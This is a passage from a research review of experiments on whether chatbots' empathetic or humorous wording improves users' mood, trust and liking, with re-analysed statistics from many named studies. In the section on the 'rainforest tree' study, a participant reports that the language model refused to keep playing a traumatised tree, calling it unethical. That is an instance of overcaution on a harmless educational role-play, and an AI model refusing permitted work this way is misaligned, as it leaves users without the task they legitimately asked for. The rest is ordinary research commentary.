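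Tone runs from 0 to 10 and happiness from 0 to 100, so a weight of 2.20 means that an error one point higher goes with 2.2 more points of happiness. Take a user who starts with a message at 2, averages 4 in the middle and finishes at 6:

| Part of the conversation | Tone | Expected tone | Error | Weight | Effect on happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 2 | 5 | −3 | 2.20 | −6.60 |
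| Middle messages | 4 | 2 | +2 | 0.55 | +1.10 |
| Last message | 6 | 2 | +4 | 0.97 | +3.88 |
| Total | | | | | −1.62 |

The model's estimate for this user is 1.6 points below its estimate for someone whose messages were neutral throughout. A journal entry has only a first error, so the estimate for a person who wrote an entry with a tone of 2 would be 6.6 points below, and the rest of the conversation accounts for the 5-point difference.

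The researchers fitted the model only to the conversations, but its predictions for the journal writers correlated at 0.47 with their average happiness. When they used it to simulate the experiment, chatting helped most on painful topics, as it had in the real data, but the pattern was only about two-thirds as strong. The model's typical error for a single conversation was 23 points on the 100-point scale, so it is much better at describing averages than at predicting how one person will feel.

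It is also weak evidence that expectations matter. Because the model measures every later message against the first, its terms can be rearranged:

2.20 × (first − 5) + 0.55 × (middle − first) + 0.97 × (last − first)
= 0.68 × first + 0.55 × middle + 0.97 × last − 11

The second line contains no expectations. It describes people who are happier when they write more positive messages, particularly at the end, and it gives the same −1.62 for the user in the table. The two versions always make the same predictions, so these data cannot distinguish between them. Rearranging the terms also changes which message seems most important. Heffner and colleagues take the large first weight as evidence that the start of a conversation has a special influence on happiness, but in the second line the last message counts for more than the first.

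The model also cannot show whether writing something hopeful makes people happier or whether people who already feel happier write more hopefully.

### What a journal cannot control for

The chatbot answered people, asked them questions and gave them something new to read, which a journal doesn't do. Chatbot users also rated their happiness after about five minutes on a topic, while journal writers rated theirs after about one. Someone who has just described the worst thing a friend ever did to them may feel better four minutes later regardless of what they do in that time.

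Heffner and colleagues say that their design isolates the effect of interacting with the chatbot from the effect of reflecting alone. Apart from the timing, it comes fairly close to doing so. But without a neutral control, it cannot separate the effect of empathetic wording from that of having a partner who responds, so the wording could account for almost all of the 18-point advantage on hurt feelings or hardly any of it. The advantage is also an immediate effect, and only longer studies, such as a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, can show what happens with repeated use.

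A much larger trial had a neutral control but tested guided exercises rather than empathetic language. In *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning In Life*, Schoene, Lyubomirsky and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,936 people to the control or to one of four chatbots, which led them through savouring, gratitude, finding meaning, or seeing their life as a hero's journey. All four chatbots improved people's affect. Listing things to be grateful for can cheer people up without a chatbot, so the benefit may have come from the exercises rather than the chatbots' wording. The source is a conference abstract, which gives no effect sizes, and the talk was later withdrawn from the programme.

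### Experiments that vary the wording

Research on agents that comfort users began long before language models. *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion* (de Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas, 2020) reviews earlier evidence that agents could reduce users' stress and frustration. It also cites an experiment in which people rated agents with empathetic replies as more likeable, trustworthy, caring and supportive than agents without them. Those ratings measure opinions of the agent, whereas de Gennaro and colleagues set out to measure users' mood.

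Researchers first made 128 people feel left out. Each participant wrote a profile for what looked like a social network of fellow students. The other members were scripted, and the participant's profile received one "like" while the rest received four on average. Positive affect fell by 0.80 standard deviations and negative affect rose by 0.42. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to talk about the experience with Rose, an animated chatbot with a woman's face and voice, or to answer the same questions in an online form. If a participant reported feeling ignored, Rose replied, "Oh, what a pity! I can't tell you how sorry I am," while the form displayed, "Thank you for your feedback."

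Afterwards, Rose's group rated their mood at 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the control group rated theirs at 3.45. The difference is 0.37 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.72, p = 0.040), so the true effect could be substantial or close to nothing. Both averages are slightly below the midpoint of 4, so Rose made people feel somewhat better after a bad experience but did not make them cheerful.

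The control is better than a blank page, because both groups answered the same questions and had the same chance to vent about the experience. But Rose also had a face and a voice, made small talk and joked about being able to sing and dance. She told people, "I hope this conversation lifts your spirits", just before they rated their mood. De Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that they varied both the presence of a chatbot and its empathy. They suggest using a control chatbot that doesn't try to make people feel better, and expect a smaller effect with that comparison.

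Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, ran that kind of comparison with a language model. They gave 30 friends and relatives an imaginary computer problem, such as Word crashing whenever it opened, and a mood to go with it, such as being tired after a rough day at work. Fourteen got help from a version of GPT-3.5 that adjusted its tone to the emotion in each message, and the other 16 from a version instructed to stay stoic and focus on the problem. As intended, 93 per cent of the stoic chatbot's replies were close to neutral in tone, while the sensitive chatbot's tone varied with the user's.

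Negative emotion fell from 2.49 to 1.90 on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the groups. However, people trusted the sensitive chatbot more than the stoic one (4.1 against 3.1 out of 5) and were more willing to use it again (4.4 against 3.3). They also thought it more knowledgeable, although it solved no more problems. Surprisingly, the difference in the rating closest to empathy, whether the chatbot was "supportive and understanding", narrowly missed statistical significance.

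Brun and colleagues describe the work as a pilot for a university course, and it can't rule out a useful effect on mood. With groups of 14 and 16 people, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was very large, about one standard deviation. Because the participants were pretending to be upset, much of the fall in negative emotion may have come from people dropping the role once their imaginary problem was over, which would have happened with any chatbot.

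A comparison in a medical setting had a similar result. *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support* tested a basic and an empathic version of software that helps clinicians make decisions. Users' self-reported stress fell by an average of 0.76 points with the basic version and 0.84 with the empathic one, a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations. Stress rose in four people who used the basic version and one who used the empathic version. This may hint that empathy protects against a bad reaction, but too few people were affected to tell. Most users reported neutral emotions with either version, so there was little distress for empathetic language to reduce.

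### Empathy for somebody else

In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in Amsterdam that tested whether an agent's empathetic tone could make people care more about a third person. Sixty participants read about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman with family and money troubles, then discussed her with either a Pepper robot or a voice chatbot. Both used GPT-4o, with instructions to be either empathetic or neutral. Afterwards, participants said how many hours they would spend stuffing envelopes for Katie's fundraiser.

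| Agent | Tone | Average hours offered | Agent's perceived empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Empathetic | 3.4 | 25.3 |
| Robot | Neutral | 4.0 | 25.7 |
| Chatbot | Empathetic | 4.6 | 24.1 |
| Chatbot | Neutral | 3.0 | 24.8 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The published tests are flawed because their degrees of freedom fit 30 participants, not 60. Recalculating the test for volunteering from the published averages and standard deviations, with 15 people per group, gives F(3, 56) = 0.96 and a p-value of about 0.4, so the differences in volunteering are still not significant. Averaged over robot and chatbot, participants in the empathetic groups volunteered half an hour more, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly one hour less to two hours more.

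This experiment provides little evidence about empathetic wording because participants rated the neutral agents as slightly more empathetic than the empathetic ones, as the last column shows. They apparently did not notice the difference that the instructions were meant to create. Darwesh and colleagues suggest that the cues were too subtle. GPT-4o may also have been so warm by default that asking for neutrality changed little. Even if the instructions had worked, the experiment would have measured what participants were willing to do for Katie rather than how they themselves felt.

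### The parts of an empathetic reply

Replies described as "empathetic" can do different things, some of which may help while others do harm. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) separates reappraisal, which offers a new way of seeing the situation, from validation, encouragement and advice. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) grades reappraisal on a four-point scale, from accepting the user's first interpretation to guiding them carefully through another one. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) adds indirect ways for an exercise-coaching chatbot to name a feeling.

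| Component | What the agent does | Example from these schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Treats the feeling as normal | "that's really hard" |
| Reappraisal | Offers another interpretation | "it may not be entirely about you" |
| Encouragement | Expresses confidence in the user | "You've got this" |
| Advice | Suggests something to do | "try not to think about the past" |
| Self-disclosure | Claims a similar experience | "That happened to me too" |
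| Attribution to others | Names the feeling as one that other people would have | "Many people in your position would be quite annoyed" |

When a social agent expresses sympathy by describing a past experience of its own, the account is usually false. The agent can convey much the same sympathy by describing other people's experiences instead.

These distinctions suggest another explanation for some of the earlier results. Rose offered participants a reappraisal by telling them that the others had probably been distracted. If participants then felt less rejected, it may have been because they now had a reason to doubt that anyone had rejected them, not because Rose expressed sympathy.

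Reappraisal may help by itself, though the evidence comes from a study without a control group. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, tested a single session in which a language model helped people reinterpret a stressful situation. According to the preprint, stress fell by 0.29 points, about a third of the standard deviation of the changes. Users' messages also became more positive during the session, as they did in Heffner and colleagues' conversations on painful topics. Because this chatbot openly tries to change people's interpretations, the similar shift makes it harder to attribute Heffner and colleagues' result to sympathy alone.

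Researchers also easily mistake practical help for empathy. In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) propose that people feel heard when a reply shows an understanding of their situation, validates their emotions and encourages them to act. They collected 3,652 replies that language models, members of the public and mental health professionals wrote to people facing online abuse. They asked 431 readers to imagine being the target of the abuse and rate a sample of the replies. GPT-4o's replies made readers feel more heard and more able to cope than the human replies did.

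The largest gap was in encouragement to act, where readers gave GPT-4o 5.2 out of 7 and the professionals 3.6. For understanding the situation, the scores were 5.0 and 4.2. The language models also suggested an average of 5.6 ways of coping per reply, compared with 1.3 for the human writers. Some readers may have felt more able to cope because they had more ideas about what to do. Bergner and colleagues did not include a language model that gave the same advice without sympathy, so their results cannot show what the sympathy added. Another limitation is that their readers were imagining the abuse.

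Sympathy and advice may work best together. In *From Dyads to Groups*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which people received support from one AI agent or from several in a group chat. Two agents seemed more helpful than one, but adding more made little further difference. The mix of emotional support and information also mattered, and the researchers recommend giving the agents complementary roles. The experiments measured how helpful people thought the support was, so people may have rated it higher without feeling any better.

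### When the agent seems distressed

The clearest evidence that wording alone can change a user's feelings comes from a study in which an agent made people feel worse. In *Chatting with an LLM-based AI elicits affective and cognitive processes in education*, Spangenberger, Reuth and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 122 trainee teachers in Germany to three groups to learn about selective logging in the Amazon. Two groups chatted with a language model that played a rainforest tree, and the third read a letter from the tree containing the same facts.

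The two chatbots used the same model and differed only in their instructions. In earlier research on social media writing, people who scored high on empathy used more words about themselves, pain and sadness, and people who scored high on compassion used more words about love, optimism and connection with others. Spangenberger and colleagues therefore had the "empathic" tree speak of its own emotional pain and made the "compassionate" tree hopeful and friendly.

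Users of the suffering tree reported more distress (1.90 on a scale from 0 to 4) than users of the hopeful tree (1.40) or readers of the letter (1.52). The gap between the two trees is about 0.75 standard deviations, twice the size of Rose's effect on mood. One participant complained that "the tree was very whiny" and that they had learned less about logging than they wanted, although all three groups gained similar amounts of knowledge. Another found that the model refused to keep playing "a traumatised tree in emotional pain", calling it unethical.

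The study does not show that sympathy for users upsets them, because the suffering tree was asking for sympathy, not offering it, and so wasn't using empathetic language as defined here. But an agent can do both at once. "It breaks my heart to read this", unlike "That must hurt", gives users the agent's unhappiness to worry about as well as their own.

A survey of people who use ordinary chatbots and voice assistants had similar findings. For *Empathy in action*, Lee, Shin and Yoo (2026) first asked 166 people in the United States and South Korea when an agent had seemed to empathise with them. Some described a chatbot remembering an earlier conversation, and others described an assistant offering relaxing music when they were sad. The researchers grouped the answers into four traits and asked another 200 people in South Korea to rate agents on them.

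Agents that listened attentively and tailored their answers seemed more understanding and more concerned. Agents that tailored their answers also seemed less distressed. Agents that expressed emotion seemed more understanding but also more distressed, as did agents with attractive, humanlike personas. Lee and colleagues surveyed people about their impressions of agents and did not assign anyone to a more or less expressive one. Their survey and the tree experiment together suggest that it is safer for an agent to show that it has understood the user's feelings than to claim strong feelings of its own. No experiment described here has compared those two kinds of reply to the same troubled user.

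### How large and how reliable the effect is

Simply talking to a chatbot appears to have a moderate benefit. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of studies with adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced stress by 0.41 standard deviations more than various control conditions did (95 per cent interval 0.31 to 0.50, from six studies). That is close to the 0.37 for Rose and the nearly 0.5 for Heffner and colleagues' chatbot, but none of these figures measures the effect of the chatbot's wording alone.

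Studies comparing empathetic and non-empathetic versions of a language model have so far found little evidence that empathetic language improves users' mood. The clinical software showed a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. Brun and colleagues detected no benefit to mood, although users thought more highly of the empathetic chatbot. Qin and colleagues found a larger psychological benefit, but it included the sense of being supported.

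These null results don't rule out a benefit from empathetic language, because small effects on mood take hundreds of people per group to detect. Brun and colleagues had 30 participants in total, and the pilot for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* had nine people with its empathetic chatbot and eight with the non-empathetic one. Both language-model comparisons also involved users who had little to be upset about, whereas Heffner and colleagues found the largest gains when people talked about guilt, depression and hurt feelings.

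A fairly small experiment on those painful topics could settle much of this. One group would talk to Heffner and colleagues' chatbot, and the other to the same model instructed to ask the same questions without sympathy or reassurance. If empathetic wording accounts for half of the 18-point advantage on hurt feelings, and happiness ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 120 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. That is fewer than Heffner and colleagues recruited to keep a journal.

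## Humorous language: amusement, liking and mood

An agent can also try to cheer people up by being funny. Language models now write jokes that people laugh at. Researchers have mostly measured whether users like or trust a joking agent, and very rarely whether the jokes improve users' mood. In the experiments so far, gentle jokes have brought small benefits or none, and jokes at the user's expense have done clear damage.

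### How a joke produces amusement

*A funny companion* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) uses a pun to explain how humour amuses people: "A bicycle cannot stand on its own because it is two-tired." "Two-tired" literally means that the bicycle has two tyres, but it also sounds like "too tired", which a bicycle can't be. The reader notices this incongruity and then resolves it by seeing that both meanings explain why the bicycle falls over. In the two-stage model that the psychologist Jerry Suls proposed in 1972, amusement comes from noticing that something doesn't fit and then finding an interpretation in which it does. In their survey of humour in computing, Nijholt, Niculescu and colleagues describe the listener as going from surprise and confusion to understanding.

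A joke can fail at either stage. Someone who misses the second meaning of "two-tired" reads only a remark about bicycles, and someone who finds the word odd but can't see why is left puzzled. A person who sees the punchline coming is also less surprised. Rao and colleagues asked people to guess each punchline before reading it. Participants rated the puns they had guessed correctly 3.11 out of 5 for funniness, compared with 3.33 for the rest. The gap is small, so surprise may matter less than the theory implies, or the satisfaction of guessing right may have partly made up for the lost surprise.

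Amusement does not always improve a person's mood. Someone who has just lost their job can laugh at a pun and feel just as wretched a minute later. Funniness ratings are an even weaker guide to mood, because people can recognise a clever joke without feeling amused. A researcher who asks about mood at the end of a ten-minute conversation may detect little of the pleasure that a joke gave in the third minute.

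### Laughing at a machine's jokes

Rao and colleagues describe how quickly computer-generated jokes have improved. In 1994, schoolchildren gave low ratings to jokes generated by Binsted and Ritchie's program. Thirty years later, Gorenz and Schwarz found that people who didn't know the source rated ChatGPT 3.5's jokes as equal to human ones, and sometimes as funnier. Undark's *AI Can Make You Laugh. But Can It Ever Be Truly Humorous?* (2025) reports that Toplyn and Amir recorded performances of AI-written and human-written jokes, measured how long and how loudly people laughed, and found that the two kinds did equally well. Laughter is a more direct sign of amusement than a rating, although people also laugh because those around them are laughing.

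People might still enjoy a joke less if they knew that a machine had written it. Bower and Steyvers (2021), in *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, tested this in two experiments, which Rao and colleagues summarise. When people had to guess where each joke came from, they rated jokes they attributed to humans highest and those they attributed to AI lowest. This could reflect prejudice against AI, but people also tended to assume that weak jokes came from AI, so they may have guessed AI because they disliked the joke. When the researchers disclosed a source, which is a better test because only the label differed, identical jokes received similar ratings regardless of the label.

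Rao and colleagues looked for differences that might not appear in ratings. They recorded the brain activity of 57 Mandarin speakers reading 90 puns. Some participants believed the puns came from an AI companion and others believed they came from a human partner, but everyone saw the same scripted material. To make the story convincing, the researchers first had the AI group chat with a GPT-4 chatbot for three minutes.

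One set-up was "The heart of a turtle is shaped like an arrow." The punchline was a four-character idiom about longing to return home, in which the character for "return" sounds like the one for "turtle" and the last two characters mean "like an arrow". For comparison, participants also read set-ups that led to the same idioms in their ordinary sense. On a five-point scale, they rated the puns 1.94 points funnier than the plain versions in the AI group and 1.63 points funnier in the human group. The difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.088).

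The brain recordings differed more. The N400 is a dip in scalp voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is deeper when the word is unexpected or hard to fit with what came before. Puns deepened it by 1.31 microvolts in the human group but by only 0.26 in the AI group. The late positive potential is a slower rise in voltage, which Rao and colleagues measured between 1 and 1.8 seconds after the punchline. It tends to be larger when people react emotionally to something or stop to evaluate it. Puns raised it by 2.68 microvolts in the AI group and 0.27 in the human group. Rao and colleagues suggest that people put less effort into working out a joke they thought a machine had told, then reacted more strongly because they hadn't expected it to manage a pun that depends on Chinese culture.

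Neither signal measures mood. The N400 reflects how people process meaning, and a large one can follow a sentence that is odd but not funny. The late positive potential rose with funniness ratings, but it also responds to novelty, attention and broken social expectations, so it can't distinguish enjoyment of a good joke from surprise that a chatbot made one. Rao and colleagues did not ask participants whether they felt happier after the 90 puns.

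The evidence for the brain differences is also weaker than it first appears. The main test of the late signal gives a very high t-value of 14.76, but it uses separate readings from 41 electrodes and doesn't allow for differences in how strongly people respond to puns. When Rao and colleagues averaged the readings over the front of the scalp, the corresponding comparison gave a t-value of 2.36 (p = 0.021).

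### Four ways to recommend a film

Dregger and colleagues tested whether the style of humour matters. Their German-language chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, asked about preferred genres, periods, actors and directors, then recommended films. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. Three used aggressive, affiliative or self-defeating humour, one was serious, and one had no personality instructions. Of the 217 participants, the researchers analysed the 172 who had exchanged at least five turns and spent at least 12 minutes, in groups of 31 to 39.

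Users then rated how much of each style they had noticed.

| Chatbot's instructions | Aggressive humour noticed | Affiliative humour noticed | Self-defeating humour noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 4.00 | 2.87 | 2.64 |
| Affiliative | 2.29 | 3.04 | 2.85 |
| Self-defeating | 2.25 | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Serious | 1.91 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| No personality | 1.88 | 2.09 | 2.35 |

Users easily recognised aggressive humour but found the two friendly styles harder to tell apart. On average, they noticed more affiliative humour in the self-defeating chatbot than in the one instructed to be affiliative. The experiment is therefore a good test of hostile jokes against friendly ones, but a poor way to compare the two friendly styles.

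Enjoyment of the conversation, the measure closest to a feeling, did not differ significantly between the five versions (F(4, 167) = 2.01, p = 0.09). Satisfaction did (F(4, 167) = 6.97, p < 0.001), and so did social presence, the sense of dealing with another social being (F(4, 167) = 3.50, p = 0.009). Aggressive humour accounted for most of these differences. Average satisfaction was 2.77 for aggressive humour, compared with 3.51 for affiliative humour, 3.69 for the serious chatbot and 3.68 for the one with no personality instructions. The aggressive chatbot scored about 1.1 standard deviations below the one with no personality instructions, which is a very large difference. For social presence, the significant difference was between aggressive humour (2.50) and affiliative humour (3.17).

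Friendly jokes did not make people more satisfied than no jokes. The affiliative chatbot scored 0.17 points lower than the one with no personality instructions (95 per cent interval roughly 0.62 lower to 0.28 higher), so a benefit of more than about 0.3 standard deviations is unlikely. Films are a light subject, which made this a reasonable setting to look for a benefit from jokes among people seeking information.

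Humour may have more effect when users have no task to complete. *Can a Humorous Conversational Agent Enhance Learning Experience and Outcomes?* (Ceha, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments by Dybala and colleagues in which people who were only chatting found a punning chatbot more natural, interesting, human-like and likeable than a serious one. Dybala and colleagues argued that humour matters more in agents meant mainly to entertain and socialise. That seems plausible, but these results are again people's opinions of the agent.

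### Earlier experiments with jokes

Later papers disagree about the results of a 1999 experiment by Morkes, Kernal and Nass. *Making Social Robots More Attractive* (Niculescu, van Dijk and colleagues, 2013) reports that people who received humorous comments from a computer found it more likeable, competent and cooperative, and smiled and laughed more. Ceha and colleagues write that the jokes made a partner more likeable if people thought it was human, but that people who knew it was a computer became less social and laughed less.

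The two accounts probably rest on different comparisons. As Rao and colleagues describe the experiment, people were less sociable and less amused with a joking computer than with a person who joked through a computer. The jokes could still have made the computer more popular than one that told none.

Niculescu and colleagues ran their own experiment in Singapore, where 28 people talked to a robot receptionist. The robot told two jokes while describing the building. When asked whether the canteen served chicken feet, a local delicacy, it replied with a line about shoes. The other joke was that a mosquito can fly but a fly cannot mosquito. Most participants (81 per cent) visibly smiled or laughed, and they rated the joking robot as more entertaining than a serious one.

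Participants' feelings changed much less. On a seven-point scale covering seven feelings, the median was 4.85 with the joking robot and 4.29 with the serious one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the seven feelings, only comfort improved significantly.

Even the small difference may not be due to the jokes, because the joking robot also had a higher-pitched voice. In another part of the experiment, without jokes, people reported a median of 4.57 with the higher voice and 3.87 with the lower one. That gap of 0.70 points is larger than the 0.56 points found when the higher-voiced robot also joked, so the voice alone could account for the whole difference. Subtracting medians from two different tasks is crude, but it's the best available way to separate the effect of the jokes from that of the voice.

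People took the robot seriously despite its humour. More than half of the participants came back to complain that the canteen stall it had recommended, which the researchers had made up, did not sell chicken feet.

Ceha and colleagues studied jokes over a longer session, recruiting 58 people to spend about 40 minutes teaching a text-based agent called Sigma to classify rocks. They analysed data from 53 of them. After each activity, Sigma had an 80 per cent chance of adding a remark. One version told rock jokes ("What did the one volcano say to the other?... I lava you!"), another made fun of its own slow learning, and a neutral version said the topic was interesting.

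Learners rated both joking versions as having more of a sense of humour than the neutral one, but did not find them significantly funnier or more likeable. Enjoyment and pressure ratings on the main questionnaires did not differ significantly between groups, and quiz scores improved by similar amounts. With about 18 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Learners also picked a cartoon figure to represent their mood. Those who had taught the self-mocking agent chose the neutral figure more often than the others did. Because Ceha and colleagues asked about mood only afterwards, their result doesn't show whether the self-mockery lowered a good mood or left a neutral one unchanged.

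Learners who heard the rock jokes went on teaching for longer, apparently by about eight minutes, though some of the extra time may have gone on reading the jokes. Ceha and colleagues conclude that affiliative humour can increase motivation and effort. But the motivation that rose was external, meaning that people were working for something outside the task, such as payment. That result is odd if the jokes had made teaching more fun.

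### Humour compared with empathy

In *Empathic, humorous, and…trustworthy?*, Jonas and Taddicken studied both kinds of language in one conversation. In Germany, 36 people in a laboratory and 503 online watched a nine-and-a-half-minute video of someone asking a talking AI about nutritional supplements. The AI's answers were mostly factual, with an occasional empathic or humorous remark. Throughout the video, viewers moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how trustworthy the AI seemed at that moment.

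In the laboratory, trust averaged 66. After each humorous remark it fell to between 33 and 39, then quickly recovered. One empathic remark preceded a drop to 51, and the other three had no noticeable effect. Trust was highest when the AI cited its sources, distinguished between cases or explained the risks of supplements. The online results were similar but less pronounced. About three-quarters of the online sample belonged to groups that trusted the AI less after jokes, and the remaining quarter mostly trusted or distrusted it throughout.

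Interviews with 15 of the laboratory participants help to explain the difference. Some found the jokes unprofessional because they expected a source of scientific information to be as factual as a doctor. Others found them fake, and one said the humour "actually makes me trust it less". Interviewees had similar doubts about the empathic remarks but noticed them less. One explained that an AI says "I can understand that" because it has learned that people say such things, so the phrase is easy to ignore. Empathy did better than humour here largely because viewers hardly noticed it, so the result is weak support for using it.

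These results do not show that sympathy works better in general. The viewers watched someone else's conversation, and Jonas and Taddicken did not test a version without the remarks. Their slider measured trust in information about supplements, which a joke might reduce even while amusing the listener. They also placed the jokes alongside the explanations, whereas one interviewee suggested that humour could help if it illustrated the point.

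Niculescu and colleagues also tested empathy, though not directly against humour. They asked participants to imagine that they had left a bag full of documents in a taxi. Half met a robot that told them they must be very worried, and half met one that answered "Okay." The sympathetic robot made people feel more confident, but it did not significantly improve their feelings overall. In both the joke test and the sympathy test, one of the seven feelings measured improved significantly. If the seven answers were independent and neither jokes nor sympathy had any effect, at least one answer in each test would still pass the usual significance threshold about 30 per cent of the time.

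### Mood before and after

Almost no recent experiments seem to measure mood before and after an agent's jokes and include a neutral agent for comparison. The closest work has other aims. In *Self-initiated humour protocol*, Edalat, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 27 adults to practise laughing for 20 minutes a day over eight weeks, with help from a chatbot and a virtual-reality avatar of themselves as children. Participants learned to laugh at finished chores, their own mistakes and eventually their misfortunes. Three months after the course ended, their wellbeing had improved greatly.

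The study had no control group, and the chatbot's wit was a small part of it. Participants also attended weekly online sessions led by the originator of the method, kept diaries and did exercises to build affection towards their childhood selves. Five of the 32 participants dropped out. The purpose was to teach people to find things funny for themselves. That may well be more useful than telling them jokes, but it means the study provides little evidence about whether an agent should joke.

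Another recent experiment, *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026), included a proper comparison but measured people's responses to stories rather than their mood. In it, 31 people aged 61 to 82 evaluated health stories that a language model had written with or without humour. The instructions for the humorous stories called for mild mismatches between what the narrator intended and what happened, and for an ending with "a small win that doesn't take itself too seriously". They ruled out sarcasm, teasing and ridicule. These instructions are more careful than "be funny", and researchers could use them in a mood experiment.

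There is even less evidence about how humor affects distressed users, for whom the question matters most. Edalat and colleagues excluded anyone with more severe symptoms of depression or anxiety. Much of what researchers know about joking with unhappy people comes from studies of service failures, where the unhappiness is usually mild and caused by the machine.

*Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* reports that Yang and colleagues found people rated a robot more highly when it responded to a minor failure with humour than with a standard reply. Green and colleagues found that humour limited the damage a failure did to a robot's perceived warmth and competence. Nijholt and colleagues describe how a chatbot that can't find an answer can make a joke that prompts the user to rephrase the question.

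Whether a humorous apology helps depends on the robot and the severity of the failure. In three online experiments reported in *Polite or playful?* (Cho, Bae and colleagues, 2026), people imagined a robot letting them down. Humorous apologies from a warm robot made them less inclined to speak badly of the service, while polite apologies worked better from a robot that seemed competent. After a severe failure, polite apologies worked better from both. Cho and colleagues attribute the pattern to expectations, since a joke from a competent robot adds a second surprise to the failure.

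None of these experiments measured mood. Sympathy is not always a safe alternative to humor after a failure. Research reported by the University of South Florida (2026) found that a chatbot that acknowledges and mirrors a customer's frustration can make the customer's reaction worse.

### When jokes fail

Nijholt and colleagues divide humour into understanding it, producing it and delivering it at the right moment, and suggest that timing may be the hardest part. Experimenters often ignore timing when they add jokes. Sigma's remarks depended on a random number, so a learner who had just struggled to compare two rocks was as likely to get a volcano pun as one who had found it easy. Some learners called the jokes distracting or a waste of time. Jokes that felt forced were also a problem for Dragut and colleagues' robot.

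Jokes can work on a serious subject, although bad timing is more likely. In *Existential Crisis* (2025), people talked to a small humanoid robot that acted as a funny healthcare assistant. Most responded well and found the conversation less clinical, while some felt that the humour didn't fit the setting or struggled to understand it. Viewers of the supplements video were much harsher, even though its subject was less intimate. The agent's role may matter as much as the topic, since people may accept a joke from an assistant that keeps them company but not from an expert they rely on for facts.

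Jokes that mock the user have had the worst results. Friends can tease each other because their shared history shows that they mean no harm, but a new chatbot has no such history with the user. An agent can avoid this problem by mocking itself instead, but that has drawbacks too. Learners were more likely to describe the self-mocking Sigma as sad, and less likely to say they had enjoyed teaching it. One said its jokes "made me feel like I wasn't doing a good job".

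That reaction makes sense for a teacher, because a pupil that keeps calling itself stupid is also commenting on the teaching. Customers may dislike self-mockery for a different reason. *The Perils of Using Self-Deprecating Humor in Service Recovery Communication* (2025) found that such jokes after a service failure could make people uncomfortable and less forgiving, though it tested companies' messages, not conversational agents. Still, four of the 18 learners who used the self-mocking version of Sigma spoke well of the jokes, and one said they made the agent seem more like a relative or a peer than a robot.

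Even harmless jokes can become tiresome within one session. Six of the 18 learners who heard the rock jokes asked for fewer of them. Each joke was new, but a pun followed almost every activity, so learners could predict when one was coming. Rao and colleagues saw no such fatigue in the late brain response. In the group that believed an AI was telling the jokes, the response to puns grew stronger during the session. But those participants had come to read jokes, whereas the learners were trying to teach Sigma about rocks.

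## Why the same words affect users differently

A sympathetic sentence that comforts one user can irritate another, and the same is true of a joke. The best-understood cause is whether users think a person or a machine wrote the words. Researchers know much less about the effects of mood, aims and personality, because few experiments have included enough people to compare different kinds of users.

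### What a label does to a kind message

A source label marks a message as coming from a person or a machine. Researchers sometimes use false labels to separate the effect of the words from the effect of users' beliefs about their source.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complicated situation they were dealing with. Each person then received a reply from either another person or Microsoft's Bing Chat, with a true or false label of its source. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI, whoever had written it. These two effects roughly cancelled out. According to Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people with accurate labels felt equally heard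 by the chatbot and by other people.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants in which a language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed them either to AI or to a person. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds while their partner was supposedly writing, and then rated the reply. Those who thought a person had written it rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathetic than those who thought AI had.

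Labeling a reply as human or AI changed people's feelings as well as their opinions. Rubin and colleagues found that replies attributed to a person evoked more positive emotions and fewer negative ones than those attributed to AI.

The result has held up with a newer model. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study as a class project, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4, and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations among 272 people. Both groups still rated their replies highly for empathy, and the label lowered the average only slightly, to 8.5 out of 10 among people who thought a machine had written their reply, compared with 9.2 in the other group.

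Label effects have generally been smaller when people read advice that was not a reply to something they had shared.

| Study | What participants read | Advantage of the "human" label in perceived empathy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | A reply to their own experience | 0.34 |
| Zhao | A reply to their own experience | 0.47 |
| *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* | Medical advice | 0.27 |
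| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Relationship advice for someone else | Not significant |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | The same, with clearer labels | 0.21, for sharing the person's emotions |

The last two rows come from *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), which collected ratings of 100 pieces of advice for a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Raters judged GPT-4's advice better than the human advice under either label, by 0.41 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second.

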